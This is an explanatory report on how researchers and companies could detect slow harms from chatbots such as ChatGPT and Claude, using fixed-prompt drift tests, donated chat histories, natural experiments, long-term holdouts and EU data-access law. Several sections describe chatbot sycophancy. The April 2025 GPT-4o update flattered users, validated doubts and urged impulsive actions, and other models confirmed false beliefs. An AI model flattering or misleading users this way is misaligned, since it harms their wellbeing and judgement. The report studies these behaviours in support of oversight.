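| Behaviour | Guidelines in the Model Spec | How much each guideline counts in training |
| Training | Several kinds of reward signal | The full list and the weights |
| Launch decisions | Ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns from A/B tests | The results a new version needs |
| The A/B test of the April 2025 update | Users seemed to like it | The number of users and the size of the difference |

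In its August 2025 post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It says it also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. But return visits are a form of engagement too, and someone who has become dependent on a chatbot also comes back every day.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has helped to show how a company can test part of an objective without publishing it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined a preference model, which scores replies in place of human raters during training. They used 360 artificial conversations in which a user invites the chatbot to do something such as make a personal decision for her or confirm a doubtful belief. For each conversation, they generated up to 32 replies and kept the one the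 preference model scored highest. If the model favoured replies that accept such invitations, those replies would be kept more often as the number of candidates grew. Their share hardly changed, so the preference model neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged them.

### What advertising changes

In 2026, OpenAI began showing adverts below ChatGPT's replies. According to Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*, the advertising business had reached an annual rate of $1 billion in August. By 21 October, the same article reports, OpenAI had extended the adverts to 89 countries, on the Free and Go plans only. OpenAI initially said it would keep adverts away from health, mental health and politics, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*.

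OpenAI promises that adverts don't influence answers, and says, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how users could trust a chatbot if its developer trained it to generate advertising revenue. That is a reasonable worry about the future, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has trained ChatGPT this way.

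OpenAI's incentive has changed, though, because an extra message from a free user can now come with an advert. Before, it used computing power without bringing in direct revenue. The separation between adverts and answers may also become harder to check. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) quotes the company as exploring "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT.

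Outsiders could look for an effect of adverts by running the same conversations every month on a Free account and on a paid account without adverts, then counting how often the chatbot on each account mentions products or ends with a question that keeps the user talking. A gap between the accounts might only mean that the two plans use different models. A gap that kept growing after adverts arrived would be more suspicious.

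### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update of 25 April 2025 combined several changes that had looked beneficial when tested separately. They included better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI doesn't say what that primary signal was.

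The updated model did well in most of OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because the users had responded well.

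The rollout started on a Thursday and finished on Friday. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

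In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to announce even subtle updates. In August it said it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it didn't describe those measures.

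The episode shows that people can notice a sudden change, since they could compare Friday's chatbot with Wednesday's. It doesn't show whether they would notice a gradual one. Suppose a chatbot endorses 20% of users' bad plans, and each monthly update raises that by 2.5 percentage points, so that after a year it endorses 50%. A company that compares each update with the previous one, and blocks any rise above 5 points, would approve all twelve. Users might not notice either, because each month's chatbot would seem much like the last.

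### Rerunning the same prompts

A fixed test can catch this kind of drift in the system:

1. Researchers write prompts and longer scripts. In one, the user describes a bad business plan. In another, she says three times that she needs to go to bed.
2. They run each script many times on every dated version of the chatbot.
3. A grader who doesn't know which version wrote a reply records whether it endorses the plan or tries to keep her talking.
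4. The researchers compare each version with the first one as well as with the previous one.

As with a holdout, the comparison with the first version catches small changes that add up. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 22% in flattering replies, researchers need about 6,500 replies from each version. After five such rises the rate is 30%, and about 290 replies each from the first and latest versions are enough. If the grader is a language model, researchers also have to regrade the old replies whenever they replace it, because a stricter grader may make the chatbot seem worse when it hasn't changed.

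OpenAI has published a test of this type for two versions of GPT-5, dated 15 August and 3 October 2025. OpenAI reports that the share of acceptable replies in difficult conversations rose from 50.7% to 97.6% for emotional reliance and from 27.3% to 92.6% for mental health. Unacceptable replies therefore fell by about 95% and 90%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates smaller reductions in real use, of about 80% for emotional reliance and 65% for mental health.

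The difference may be due to the test's unusually hard cases. But OpenAI uses the same written definitions of good and bad replies to train the model and to track its performance, so test scores could improve more than behaviour does. Outside testers can reduce this risk by keeping some of their prompts secret.

A model tested directly may not behave like the app. In April 2025, OpenAI reduced ChatGPT's sycophancy through the system prompt before it replaced the model. Researchers who sent prompts directly to the model with their own instructions would have missed that improvement. By October, ChatGPT was also redirecting some sensitive conversations to safer models. Researchers can test the app itself, but they have to save its replies every month because they can't test an earlier version later.

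Scripts also work badly for long conversations. The fifth scripted message is the same whatever the chatbot said in reply to the fourth, so the exchange soon stops making sense. But problems are likely in long conversations, and OpenAI has listed them among the areas where its safeguards need strengthening. Test accounts also usually have no history, so they can't be used to detect what Bhattacharjee and colleagues found, which is that models agreed more when they had a profile of the user.

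Like the bots that researchers use to audit feeds, this method records what a system does but not how it affects people.

### Donated conversations

Researchers can instead ask users to download and donate their chat histories. Participants remove anything they don't want to share, software strips out names, and the researchers classify what remains month by month. A history can go back years, so it may cover a period before researchers planned the study. To learn how people fared, the researchers also need survey answers from the same people. Mitchell and colleagues call for datasets that combine the two. They warn that unvalidated software gives only a weak approximation of a person's psychological state from their writing.

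Donated histories can also help researchers tell a change in the chatbot from a change in what its users write. Suppose 20% of replies were flattering in January and 32% in December. If January's version is still available, researchers can send the opening messages from both months to both versions and compare the replies.

| Flattering replies | January's chatbot | December's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
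| To January's messages | 20% | 26% |
| To December's messages | 25% | 32% |

The new version adds 6 points when the messages stay the same. The new messages add 5 points with the old version, perhaps because people have begun to ask for more reassurance. The remaining point comes from combining the new version with the new messages. The table doesn't show why people's messages changed. The cause could be a year of using the chatbot, or a recession. The method also works only for opening messages, because people write later ones in response to what the chatbot has said.

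Donors are unlikely to be typical. People who stopped using chatbots after a bad experience may never hear of the study, and people who are ashamed of their conversations may delete them or refuse to take part.

Automated classification can produce false trends as well. Phang and colleagues published instructions for 25 classifiers that detect signs such as loneliness or pet names. One version of their method checks every message and flags a conversation if any message triggers the classifier. If the classifier wrongly flags each message independently with a 1% chance, it will flag about 10% of harmless ten-message conversations and 40% of harmless fifty-message ones. If conversations got longer over a year, users would seem to be getting lonelier. Phang and colleagues point out this bias and run an analysis that adjusts for it.

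### Releases, retirements and outages

Natural experiments, such as Facebook's staggered arrival at colleges, can provide the comparison that donated conversations lack. For chatbots, researchers can use outages, model retirements and new releases, as long as the timing was unrelated to how users were feeling.

An outage takes a chatbot away from all its users at once, including a user's friends and colleagues. Researchers could use an outage to test whether people can still do their work without the chatbot, but most outages are far too short to undo a year's effect on loneliness or skills. A model's retirement lasts longer, but most users probably move to its successor, so researchers would be comparing two chatbots. Users may also be upset about losing a familiar model, which researchers could mistake for harm from the new one.

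Releases offer more opportunities because they happen often. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) used releases to look for a slow change in a large population of users. They are concerned about a feedback loop in which people pick up opinions from a chatbot, the developer trains the next version on what people write, and the new version repeats those opinions to them. People take this as independent confirmation, although it partly reflects what they said themselves.

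In their mathematical model, one chatbot and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. The chatbot gives weight λ₁ to each person's opinion, and each person gives weight λ₂ to the chatbot's. If

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1,

the group becomes confident in a wrong answer, even though everyone keeps receiving fresh evidence. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. The model assumes that nobody corrects for the double counting. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking, for example, works in the other direction.

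To test the idea, they analysed WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations from 167,062 users of a site that gave access to OpenAI's models over one year. They extracted the concepts users mentioned and focused on those related to morality, politics or religion. They calculated a diversity score, which is 0 if everyone mentions the same concept and 1 if the concepts are unrelated.

They used a regression kink design, which tests whether a trend bends on a particular date. In simplified form,

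diversity = a + b · t + c · max(0, t − T) + error,

where t is time and T is the day the site switched to a new version. The slope is b before the switch and b + c afterwards. If diversity had been falling by 0.002 a month and then fell by 0.005 a month, c would be −0.003. The design relies on other influences, such as a gradual change in who uses the site, not bending the trend on the same day.

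On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches. Results on other measures of diversity were mostly similar, although they were ambiguous for one switch. In a separate analysis of the most active 1% of users, all six measures fell after version switches, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The overall trends for concepts related to values also conflicted, with diversity falling over the year in conversations with GPT-4 and rising in those with GPT-3.5.

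The site usually switched to a new version some time after OpenAI released it, so publicity around the release is less likely to explain the results. But there are only three dates, and an election or the start of a school term can also change a trend. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why diversity fell.

Even if each switch caused a fall, that wouldn't establish a feedback loop. A new version has newer training data, but it also differs from the old one in its abilities, its style and what it refuses to discuss. Any of these differences could change what people write to it. The study measures which concepts people mention, not what they believe or how they are doing. Two people on opposite sides of a debate may use many of the same concepts.

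The rollout of adverts could give researchers a better comparison, because adverts reached different countries at different times. OpenAI began with the United States and planned pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand before expanding further. Researchers who already survey people in several countries could use difference-in-differences to compare changes in countries with and without adverts. They would still need to check whether OpenAI introduced anything else on the same schedule.

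Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools* reports that OpenAI is piloting "geo-based incrementality tests" for advertisers. Such tests usually compare sales in regions that get a campaign with sales in regions that don't. If OpenAI withheld all adverts from some regions, it could use the same method to measure how adverts affect users' trust, spending or time in ChatGPT.

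### What companies find in their own logs

Only the company can search all its users' conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI published these estimates for ChatGPT:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also counts suicidal thoughts and implicit signs) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

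ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. The groups overlap because some people show more than one sign.

False alarms matter a lot when rates are this low. Suppose 0.10% of users are at risk, and the software finds 80% of them but also flags 0.07% of everyone else. It will flag 0.15% of users, almost half of whom aren't at risk. If a revision to the software raises the false-alarm rate to 0.10%, it will flag 0.18%, even though the share of users at risk hasn't changed. OpenAI warns that its future estimates may not be comparable with these. To measure a trend, the company would have to run the same software on old and new conversations.

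Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, studied about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead a user to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't her own, or act against her values. In a severe case, the chatbot might confirm a user's belief that a government agency is following her, or a user might let it make most of her decisions.

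Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common of the three severe types, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Signs that a user had acted against their values, for instance by sending a message that Claude wrote and then regretting it, appeared in 0.018%.

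Sharma and colleagues think the last two figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret something often don't come back to tell the chatbot. But false alarms could inflate the figures. The 0.048% amounts to about 720 conversations, and a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 5,000 would produce about 300 false alarms.

The classifier was another version of Claude. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. That standard is lenient for measuring severe cases, because a classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level on every conversation that humans didn't rate severe.

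The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, especially from about June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise continued over several months, whereas a new model alone would probably cause a sudden jump.

A change in which conversations people rate could also produce the rise. Suppose 60 of 100 rated conversations are complaints about mistakes and 3 show disempowerment potential. If a better model reduces the complaints to 20, the same 3 conversations make up 5% of the remaining 60, up from 3%. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. A shift towards riskier subjects can't explain the whole rise, because the rates rose within those subjects too.

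Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to others. They also gave a thumbs-up more often when there were signs that they had adopted a false belief, but less often when there were signs that they had acted against their values. A company that relied on ratings could therefore miss harms that people don't recognise. However, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

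Neither company's estimates include a comparison group, so the 0.15% with signs of suicidal planning can't show whether ChatGPT makes such thoughts more or less common. Someone whom Claude encouraged in a conspiracy theory might have found the same encouragement on a web forum. Sharma and colleagues studied individual conversations instead of following users, so they can't tell whether anyone got worse over the year.

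### Measuring harm without knowing the objective

Researchers can measure a chatbot's effects without knowing its objective, just as a drug trial can show that a drug works before anyone understands how. They can randomly assign people to use the chatbot or do without it, then compare how loneliness or skills change in the two groups. Publishing the reward signals wouldn't replace such a trial, because an objective that looks harmless can have harmful results.

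Identifying the cause is harder. If people who use a chatbot become lonelier, the cause might be its flattery, its memory or the hours they spend on it. Even OpenAI, with full access to GPT-4o, offered only an early assessment that several changes had combined to make it sycophantic. The company could find out which changes mattered by retraining the model without each one in turn. Outsiders can vary the behaviour of an open model, as Kirk and colleagues did with friendliness, but they can't repeat the training of a commercial one.

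Predicting the effects of the next version is harder still. A year-long study of a chatbot that gets five major updates measures the combined effect of several versions, and the company may have replaced all of them by the time the results appear. Knowing the weights in the training objective would help. If outsiders knew that a company had doubled the weight on thumbs-up ratings, they would have a reason to test for flattery before anyone got hurt.

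OpenAI knew its reward signals in April 2025 and still didn't foresee the sycophancy that resulted. In the open models that Yang and colleagues tested, most of the sycophancy was already present before preference training began. Outsiders looking for slow harm would probably benefit more from access to old versions and the full results of long experiments than from access to the weights.

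## Designing a long-term comparison for a chatbot

A chatbot company could run a year-long holdout like the ones on social media. Freezing the old version is easier with a chatbot than with a feed, because the company can store an exact copy of the model. Keeping people on it is harder, since they notice when a model is out of date and can switch to a rival. Outsiders can't run a holdout, but they can randomly offer people an incentive to use a chatbot more or less. From January 2027, European law will also let some researchers request data from OpenAI, though the law may not cover ordinary conversations with ChatGPT.

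### What carries over from feeds

A company can run exactly the same language model a year later because the model is a fixed file of numbers, whereas even a frozen feed needs its click predictions retrained. To prove to an auditor that the model hasn't changed, the company can compute a hash of the file every month. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the file does. To freeze the whole chatbot, the company also has to keep the system prompt, search tool and memory rules unchanged.

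Outside researchers who use a company's public product can't count on it staying the same. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists who run trials of how access to AI changes people's performance on tasks. While preparing a study, one had noticed that a model was refusing more requests, although it was nominally the same. Paskov and colleagues point out that an update that reaches all participants alike need not bias a comparison, but the trial then measures the effect of a changing product. In a holdout, the production group is meant to use the changing product, but an unannounced update to the frozen group would defeat the purpose of freezing it.

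A chatbot has no equivalent of the chronological feed. A model trained only to predict text would be barely usable as a product, so developers also train it to answer in a particular way. Researchers can therefore only compare one designed chatbot with another, or with no chatbot.

Keeping a held-out group on an old chatbot can also drive its users away. A feed with last year's ranking still shows today's posts, but last year's chatbot may fail at tasks that the new one handles easily. Users may read about the new release and leave because they don't have it. Suppose a year of updates makes people 0.05 SD lonelier, and 30% of the held-out group moves to a rival chatbot with the same effect. The measured harm is then only 0.035 SD. If the rival instead makes people 0.20 SD lonelier, the held-out group ends up lonelier than the production group, and the updates appear to reduce loneliness.

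The company can see from its logs only that these people now use its product less, so it has to ask them what else they use. Specialists whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest an "amnesty" after the study, in which participants can admit to using forbidden tools and researchers can exclude their data. But the company should keep these people's data and analyse them in the group it assigned them to.

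### What a company could hold out

A company doesn't have to freeze the whole chatbot. It could withhold one feature and leave the rest of the product current.

| Held out | What the group gets | Slow harm it could reveal | Ethical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | January's model all year | Combined effect of a year's updates on loneliness, skills or beliefs | Protection for people in crisis must reach both groups |
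| Memory across conversations | A chatbot that starts afresh each time | Growing agreement with the user; growing attachment | People must not lose saved facts they rely on, such as allergies |
| Personality tuning | The same model with a plainer manner | Emotional dependence; less satisfaction with friends | The company must have good reason to think both personalities safe |
| Unprompted messages | A chatbot that only replies | Compulsive checking; lost sleep | Reminders that a user has asked for must still arrive |
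| Advertising | No adverts | Overspending; worse decisions | The company must not put adverts in sensitive conversations to see what happens |

Personality is probably the best thing to vary first. Both groups can have the same up-to-date model, so nobody gets a less capable product, and few people would guess which group they are in. A version holdout covers more possible harms but makes their causes harder to identify.

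To test the memory feature, the company would do better to draw the holdout from new accounts, because existing users may stay attached to the chatbot after the company turns the feature off.

An advertising holdout measures the effect of seeing adverts, but it misses any effect adverts have on how the company trains its model. If the company starts training the chatbot to prolong conversations because longer ones bring in more revenue, users with and without adverts both get that chatbot, so comparing them can't show the effect of the new training. Measuring that effect would require keeping a group of users on the earlier model.

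A company can test two features, such as memory and unprompted messages, on the same people by randomising each feature independently. A quarter of participants would have both features, a quarter would have neither, and the rest would have one or the other. Every survey answer counts towards both comparisons. The company can also check whether the two features do more harm together than their separate effects suggest, as OpenAI believes several changes did in its GPT-4o update of April 2025. But detecting that extra effect takes four times as many people as detecting a separate effect of the same size.

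Safety fixes make long-term holdouts harder to run for chatbots than for feeds. A platform can often add a filter without changing its ranking, but a developer may build better handling of suicidal users into a newly trained model, and then it can't give the held-out group the fix without also giving them the new model. Keeping them on the old model puts them at risk. OpenAI estimated that an update in October 2025 cut unacceptable replies in mental health conversations by about 65%, so people kept on the August version would have received nearly three times as many of these replies as people on the updated one.

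The company could send sensitive conversations from both groups to the same up-to-date model, as ChatGPT was already doing with some sensitive conversations that October. The company would then learn nothing from the holdout about how the two versions handle those conversations, which may be where the worst harm happens. If the company can't reliably recognise such conversations, it should end the holdout.

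### Two replies to the same message

Developers often use a much faster comparison. A user sends a message, two versions of the chatbot each write a reply, and she picks the better one without knowing which version wrote it. These are counterfactual replies, because she sees what she would have received from each version at that moment. Since both versions answer the same message, differences between users can't distort the result.

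Write x for a conversation so far. The method estimates

one-step difference = average over x of (rating of B's reply to x − rating of A's reply to x).

The question about slow harm is different:

long-term difference = average outcome after months with B − average outcome after months with A.

After a user has spent months with B, its replies have influenced what she writes, what the chatbot remembers about her and how often she opens it. A one-step comparison leaves out these effects because it takes x from conversations with whatever version she was already using and stops after one reply.

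The version that helps more in a single conversation can leave a user worse off after several months. Suppose someone who worries about her relationship asks a chatbot for reassurance in the evening, when her worry is at 6 out of 10. Version A reassures her, and her worry falls to 4. Version B asks what evidence she has, and her worry falls only to 5, so A wins every blind comparison. But after three months with A, she worries and seeks reassurance every evening, while after three months with B, she does so on three evenings a week and doesn't worry on the other four. Her end-of-evening scores add up to 28 points a week with A and 15 with B.

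To measure the long-term difference between versions A and B, a company has to assign each person to one version for months. Randomising each message separately wouldn't work, because everyone would get a mixture of A and B, and any lasting effect of A would also show up when B was answering.

Counterfactual replies become useful again later in the experiment. In the sixth month, the company can take messages from both groups and have both versions answer all of them. As with donated conversations, this separates differences between the chatbots from differences in what people write. But here the company assigned the versions at random, so any systematic difference between the two groups' messages is an effect of the version.

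Mitchell and colleagues go further and propose using long-term measures as feedback when training chatbots. That could improve the chatbots, but the company would then need a different measure for its holdout, because a chatbot trained to get good answers on a loneliness survey might change how people answer without making them less lonely.

### A year-long plan for ChatGPT

OpenAI said in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. A holdout of 0.1% would contain 1.2 million accounts. If 2% of them answered a survey, the company would get 24,000 answers. That is enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.018 SD, by the holdout formula given earlier, if the company collects many more answers from the production group. If it collects ten times as many, which means inviting 12 million people at the same response rate, the smallest effect it could detect with that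 probability is 0.019 SD. Both effects are less than a fifth of 0.1 SD, a change that one person would hardly notice.

If half of those who answered drop out during the year, the remaining 12,000 are enough to detect an effect of about 0.026 SD. Adjusting for people's scores before the freeze would lower the detectable effect to about 0.020 SD if scores a year apart correlate at 0.64, as depression scores did in the ABCD study of American children.

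The plan below covers adults. Teenagers would need a separate trial with their parents' consent.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| December | The company registers its plan, draws the groups and surveys them |
| 1 January | It freezes the model, personality and memory rules for the holdout |
| Months 1, 3 and 6 | It repeats a short survey |
| Month 12 | It repeats the full survey, emails people who have left, and tests some participants' writing or maths without a chatbot |
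| One week later | Everyone now has the current version and answers the survey again |
| Month 15 | A last survey shows whether any remaining gap has closed |

The company names one main outcome in advance, such as the average score on a standard well-being questionnaire at month 12. The secondary outcomes are loneliness, dependence on the chatbot, sleep, time spent with other people, and belief in common false claims.

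Mitchell and colleagues distinguish well-being scales that measure pleasure and satisfaction from those that measure personal growth and purpose. The survey should include both, because a flattering chatbot might raise satisfaction while reducing growth. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that existing measures are biased towards Western cultures, which is a problem for a product with users worldwide. Randomising within each country ensures that both groups answer the same translations in the same proportions, but it doesn't correct measurement errors caused by a poor translation.

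The plan should name a few subgroups, such as people under 25, people who live alone, people who use ChatGPT for company, and the heaviest 1% of users before the freeze. In a random holdout, only about 240 of the heaviest users would answer the survey, enough to detect an effect of about 0.18 SD. Adding another 100,000 heavy users to the holdout would lower the smallest detectable effect to about 0.06 SD.

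**Stopping thresholds.** If the company tests the main outcome at the 5% level in each of four surveys, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach about 19%. The company can limit this risk by stopping early only if the difference is at least 0.05 SD and significant at the 0.1% level. Three early checks then add at most 0.3 percentage points to the final test's 5% chance of a false alarm.

Severe harms need faster checks. At the rate OpenAI estimated in October 2025, about 1,800 people in the holdout would show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, and chance alone typically moves such a count by about 42. A 10% gap between the groups, or 180 people, would be a good reason to stop the comparison. The software that detects these signs should read only what users write, since a difference in the chatbot's replies could trigger false alarms in one group.

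The rule has to apply whichever version turns out to be worse. If the frozen version is worse, the company moves 1.2 million people to the current one. If the current version is worse, it has to withdraw an update from more than a billion people, which is much more expensive. A company that hasn't committed in advance to doing so will be tempted to wait for another survey.

An independent auditor checks how the company picked the accounts, compares the monthly hashes, and sends secret test messages to both versions to make sure the company has kept the old one working. The auditor receives the survey data at the same time as the company and publishes the result for every registered outcome.

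### An offer that changes use

Only the developer can freeze ChatGPT, but outside researchers can use an encouragement design, in which they randomise an offer that makes people more likely to use a chatbot. For example, they could give a random half of their participants a free subscription and a lesson in how to use the chatbot. Everyone in both halves can still choose whether to use it.

Suppose 40% of people without the offer use the chatbot and 60% of people with it do. After six months, the group with the offer is 0.01 SD lonelier. The offer changed the behaviour of only a fifth of the group, so the researchers divide:

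effect of use = difference in outcome ÷ difference in use = 0.01 ÷ 0.20 = 0.05 SD.

Allcott and colleagues made a similar calculation when they adjusted their deactivation results for people who hadn't stayed off Facebook. It depends on several assumptions:

- Chance alone decides who gets the offer.
- The offer changes how many people use the chatbot.
- The offer affects loneliness only by changing use.
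- Nobody uses the chatbot less because of the offer.
- One person's offer doesn't affect anyone else's loneliness.

The third is the easiest to violate. If receiving a present or attending the lesson lowers loneliness by 0.01 SD, chatbot use must have raised it by 0.02 SD to produce a total of +0.01. The true effect is then 0.10 SD, twice the estimate. A free subscription would also be a poor way to study adverts, because it may give people a better model as well as removing the adverts.

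The result applies only to people who used the chatbot because of the offer. It leaves out the 40% who would have used it anyway, probably including most of the heaviest users. To study them, researchers could offer a randomly chosen group of them payment for setting a daily time limit.

The biggest drawback is the sample size. Because the offer changes chatbot use for only a fifth of people, an effect of 0.05 SD on those people becomes a difference of 0.01 SD between the groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the researchers need about 157,000 people per group. With 3,000 per group, the smallest effect they could detect with the same probability is about 0.36 SD. If they could assign use directly and everyone complied, they would need only about 6,300 per group to detect the 0.05 SD effect. If they instead recruit people who don't yet use chatbots, and the offer raises use from 10%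 to 80%, they need about 12,800 per group.

### Requesting data under European law

Researchers who can't run a large experiment may be able to get the results of one. The EU's Digital Services Act lets them request internal data from online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026) reports that it was the first AI chatbot to come under the Act. The extra duties don't start until January 2027. Researchers can't use the Act to request data on chatbots that the Commission hasn't designated, either in their own right or as part of a larger service.

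According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), an applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and promise to publish the results free of charge. The project must help to detect or understand a systemic risk in the EU, or to assess what a company is doing about one. Such risks include serious harm to people's mental well-being. The national regulator, which for ChatGPT is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, has 80 working days to decide whether to send the company a formal request.

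The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), which sets out the procedure, gives A/B test results as an example of data that researchers can request. Companies can't refuse automatically on commercial grounds, though such concerns can lead to stricter conditions, such as analysing the data only on a secure system. But a company can ask the regulator to change a request if the data don't exist, so the law gives access only to experiments that the company has already run. Researchers couldn't, for example, get results on loneliness from OpenAI if it had never measured loneliness in a long holdout.

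Researchers may also struggle to request the right data, because they have to specify what they need, and show that they need it, without knowing what the company holds. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* describes this as a "data standoff". Companies have to publish catalogues of their data, but these don't have to be complete. Enforcement of researchers' access to public data has also been slow. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency notes that in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found Meta and TikTok in breach of their duties to provide this access.

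It is unclear whether ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act covers conversations at all. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that asking for the names of the candidates in a local election should fall under the Act, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, are more hopeful, because the decision doesn't seem to separate ChatGPT's functions and OpenAI has to assess risks from its service and "related systems", which could include the chat function. But they also mention that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging.

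In *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, the legal scholar Mast (2026) considers the designation defensible but says its consequences depend on how the Commission applies it. How the Commission applies it matters more for slow harm than for most other uses of the law, because a study of loneliness would need data on the conversations whose status is uncertain.

The Act doesn't require holdouts. In an April 2025 guide for EU policymakers, Moehring and colleagues argue that platforms should treat holdouts as a leading tool for the risk assessments the Act already requires, and that the yearly auditors should check how platforms construct them. The Commission could press for this when it reviews OpenAI's first assessment, which has to cover users' physical and mental well-being. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*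 that Google added unhealthy relationships with chatbots to its latest assessment. They caution that these documents don't settle whether a company is keeping its users safe.

### Minnesota's disclosure rule

At least one American state, Minnesota, requires social media platforms to describe all product experiments on 1,000 or more users, including the conditions and results (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *2025 Minnesota Statutes*, 2025). The rule applies to platforms with more than 10,000 monthly active account holders in the state, and the Minnesota Legislature kept it in a 2026 amendment.

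The results that companies have to report cover how much people viewed or engaged with posts that users consider high or low quality, posts that fit or don't fit users' stated preferences, and posts that break the platform's rules. The clause doesn't mention loneliness, sleep or well-being, so a company could comply in full without measuring any slow harm.

The law probably doesn't cover an ordinary chatbot either. It applies to social media platforms and defines users as people with accounts on them, but someone who talks to ChatGPT usually isn't sharing anything with other users. It might be less clear whether the law covers an app on which people publish chatbot characters for others to talk to.

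### Objections to running one

The company has to pay to keep an old model running for 1.2 million people and to maintain the systems around it. It could reduce the number to 24,000 by sending the first survey before it draws the groups, then freezing the chatbot only for some of the people who answer. But it could then no longer count rare events such as signs of suicidal planning, because only about 36 people in a group that size would show them each week.

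Randomising a launch is cheaper still. A specialist interviewed by Paskov and colleagues notes that companies often release products in phases because they can't give them to everybody at once. If the company randomises the order, the people still waiting form a comparison group. But the comparison ends when the last group gets the product, so to detect slow harm, the company would have to make some people wait for months.

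**Consent.** Running a holdout without telling people is easier to defend when it affects the order of posts than when it affects a chatbot that people confide in. The company could tell all users that it runs long-term comparisons and let them opt out before it assigns the groups. The results would then apply only to those who stayed in, but the comparison between the groups would remain fair. People in the holdout would also miss a year of improvements. Doctors accept that some patients in a medical trial may miss the better treatment when they don't know which treatment that is, and a company that has never measured the long-term effects of its updates is in much the same position.

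**Privacy.** Linking survey answers to conversations creates a very sensitive record. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may reveal more in a chat than they agreed to share, and suggest techniques such as local differential privacy, which adds random noise to data before they leave the user's device. In a simple version, the phone flips a coin for each yes-or-no question. On heads it sends the true answer, and on tails it sends yes or no at random. Nobody can then be sure what any one person answered, but the company can still estimate the average. If the true rate of yes answers is 20%, however, the company needs almost six times as many people for the same precision. For most outcomes, it would be more practical to give researchers only survey scores and weekly counts, without any text.

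**Strategic reporting.** A company that expects to publish its results can choose outcomes unlikely to change, let the old version deteriorate, or describe the study too vaguely for anyone to judge it. Secrecy is already common in research on AI's effects. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with interviewees, three were not expected to be published because of commercial or security concerns. Only one person from an AI company agreed to an interview, despite several attempts to recruit more.

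A company can also avoid bad results by not looking for them. Lawyers suing Meta have used its Project Mercury against it, and other companies may conclude that it is safer never to run such a study. Laws that only give access to existing experiments strengthen this incentive, because companies that measure more have more to disclose. Requiring companies to run a holdout, as Moehring and colleagues propose for feeds, would remove this option. The requirement would work best if the regulator chose the main outcomes and the minimum number of survey responses, since a company could otherwise comply with a study too small to detect an effect.
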